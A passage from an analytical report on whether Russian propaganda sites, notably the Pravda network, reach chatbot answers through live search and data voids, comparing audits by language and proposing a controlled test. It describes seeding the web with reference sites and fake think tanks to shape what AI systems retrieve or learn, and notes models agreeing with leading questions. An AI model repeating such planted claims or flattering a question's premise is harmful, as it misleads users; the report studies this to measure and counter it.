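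They support this with the pattern of citations. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from ten narrow prompts, five of them taken from NewsGuard, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. If the network had generally corrupted the chatbots, its sites should have appeared in answers to both kinds of prompt. Other audits also found few links to the network. Maristany de las Casas found two in 300 answers, and the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the network for two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

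The contrast between broad and narrow prompts rests on only three broad ones, though, and nearly all the citations came from a single chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. The pattern also doesn't rule out seeding, because a network that publishes millions of articles about everything will still appear mainly where it has no competition. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, while Pravda copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. Their argument concerns the network's strategy, but a network can fill data voids without targeting them.

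The two explanations can both be true. Even Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, argues for the data-void explanation in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The dispute is largely about intent and how often ordinary users encounter such claims.

The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* recounts that in June 2026 Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm. They describe a plan to build reference sites and fake think tanks to influence what AI systems later "know" about the war. The documents are evidence that one Russian contractor wanted to influence chatbots, but they don't show that it succeeded or that the Pravda network has the same aim.

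Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, argues that live search is easier to manipulate because doing so requires no access to a model's training. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, notes that 98% of the pages audited for the report let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. That is weak evidence of a plan to influence AI models, since ordinary sites that want search traffic do the same. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that leading questions sometimes got the models to go along with them, but disputes the claim that Russia built the sites to influence AI models.

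GDI came closest to testing the effect of these sites by blocking 191 of them from Claude's searches. They appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers before the block and for only one afterwards. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed, going from 10 to 13. The sample is small, but it suggests that the claims also reached the model through other sites, or that the wording of the question was enough to prompt agreement. A developer can also filter sites out of its training text, as TildeOpen's did, but a chatbot can still find them in a search.

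### Rates by query language

Few audits report separate rates for each query language. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in seven languages and counted both false claims and failures to answer, according to the Social Science Research Council. The table compares its results with those of Maristany de las Casas, who gives counts for four languages. The English figure is calculated from the total.

| Query language | False or missing answers (NewsGuard) | Answers citing Russian state sources (Maristany de las Casas) |
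|---|---|---|
| Russian | 55% | Not tested |
| Chinese | 51% | Not tested |
| Spanish | 48% | 20% |
| German | 43% | 15% |
| English | 43% | About 18% |
| Italian | 39% | 20% |
| French | 34% | 15% |

The differences in the last column could easily be chance, because 20% is 12 of 60 answers and 15% is 9. Maristany de las Casas also used an internet connection in a country where people speak the query language, so location changed along with language. In NewsGuard's audit, Russian and Chinese clearly did worst. NewsGuard blames state-controlled narratives and poorer sources in those languages, which could affect training as well as search. The 55% for Russian also includes missing answers, so it isn't the share of false answers.

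The experiment by Ki and colleagues may explain why the European languages differed so little. If only one page covers a claim, commercial models will use it whatever language it is in. ChatGPT did this when it cited the same English article, a repost from the Russian state outlet RT, in answers to Italian, Spanish and German questions about Ukrainian war crimes. A data void like this, with no other page covering the claim, exists in all three languages at once. The query language should matter more for events that both sides' media cover at length but describe differently, such as a major Israeli airstrike. The audits hardly tested such events in the languages of both sides.

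### What a direct test would need

No published test appears to have asked the same questions about a war in several languages with live search both on and off, though separate tests cover each condition. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about Russian propaganda in three languages. The languages were English, Estonian and Russian, and the models had no web search, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Comparing that benchmark with the audits of live search can't isolate the effect of searching, because the questions and models also differed.

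A direct test could use the 50 Israeli airstrikes and put the questions to one current model in Hebrew and Arabic under four conditions:

| Condition | What the model reads | What the gap would show |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | No web pages | The effect of training |
| Search on | The pages it finds | The difference that users see |
| Same pages | One fixed set of Hebrew and Arabic pages | The effect of source choice, summary and training |
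| Exchanged pages | The pages found for the other language's question | Whether answers follow the pages or the query language |

With 20 runs per question, this would take 8,000 answers. The researchers would have to force the model to search in the second condition. They would also have to save every page, because search results change from day to day.

Comparing the first two conditions would show whether search widens or narrows the gap, but not how much of the remaining gap comes from search. If the gap were 34% in both, the model might have ignored the pages, or it might have used an equally uneven set of reports in place of what it learned in training. Exchanging the pages would distinguish these cases. If the Hebrew answers rose to the level of the Arabic ones when the model read the pages from the Arabic search, the gap would come mainly from the search query and the ranking. If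 they stayed low, it would come from the model's choice of sources or its training.

The test should also include airstrikes that happened after the model's training data ended. With search off, the model could only guess at a figure or give none, so any reliable figure it gave with search on would have to come from the pages it retrieved.
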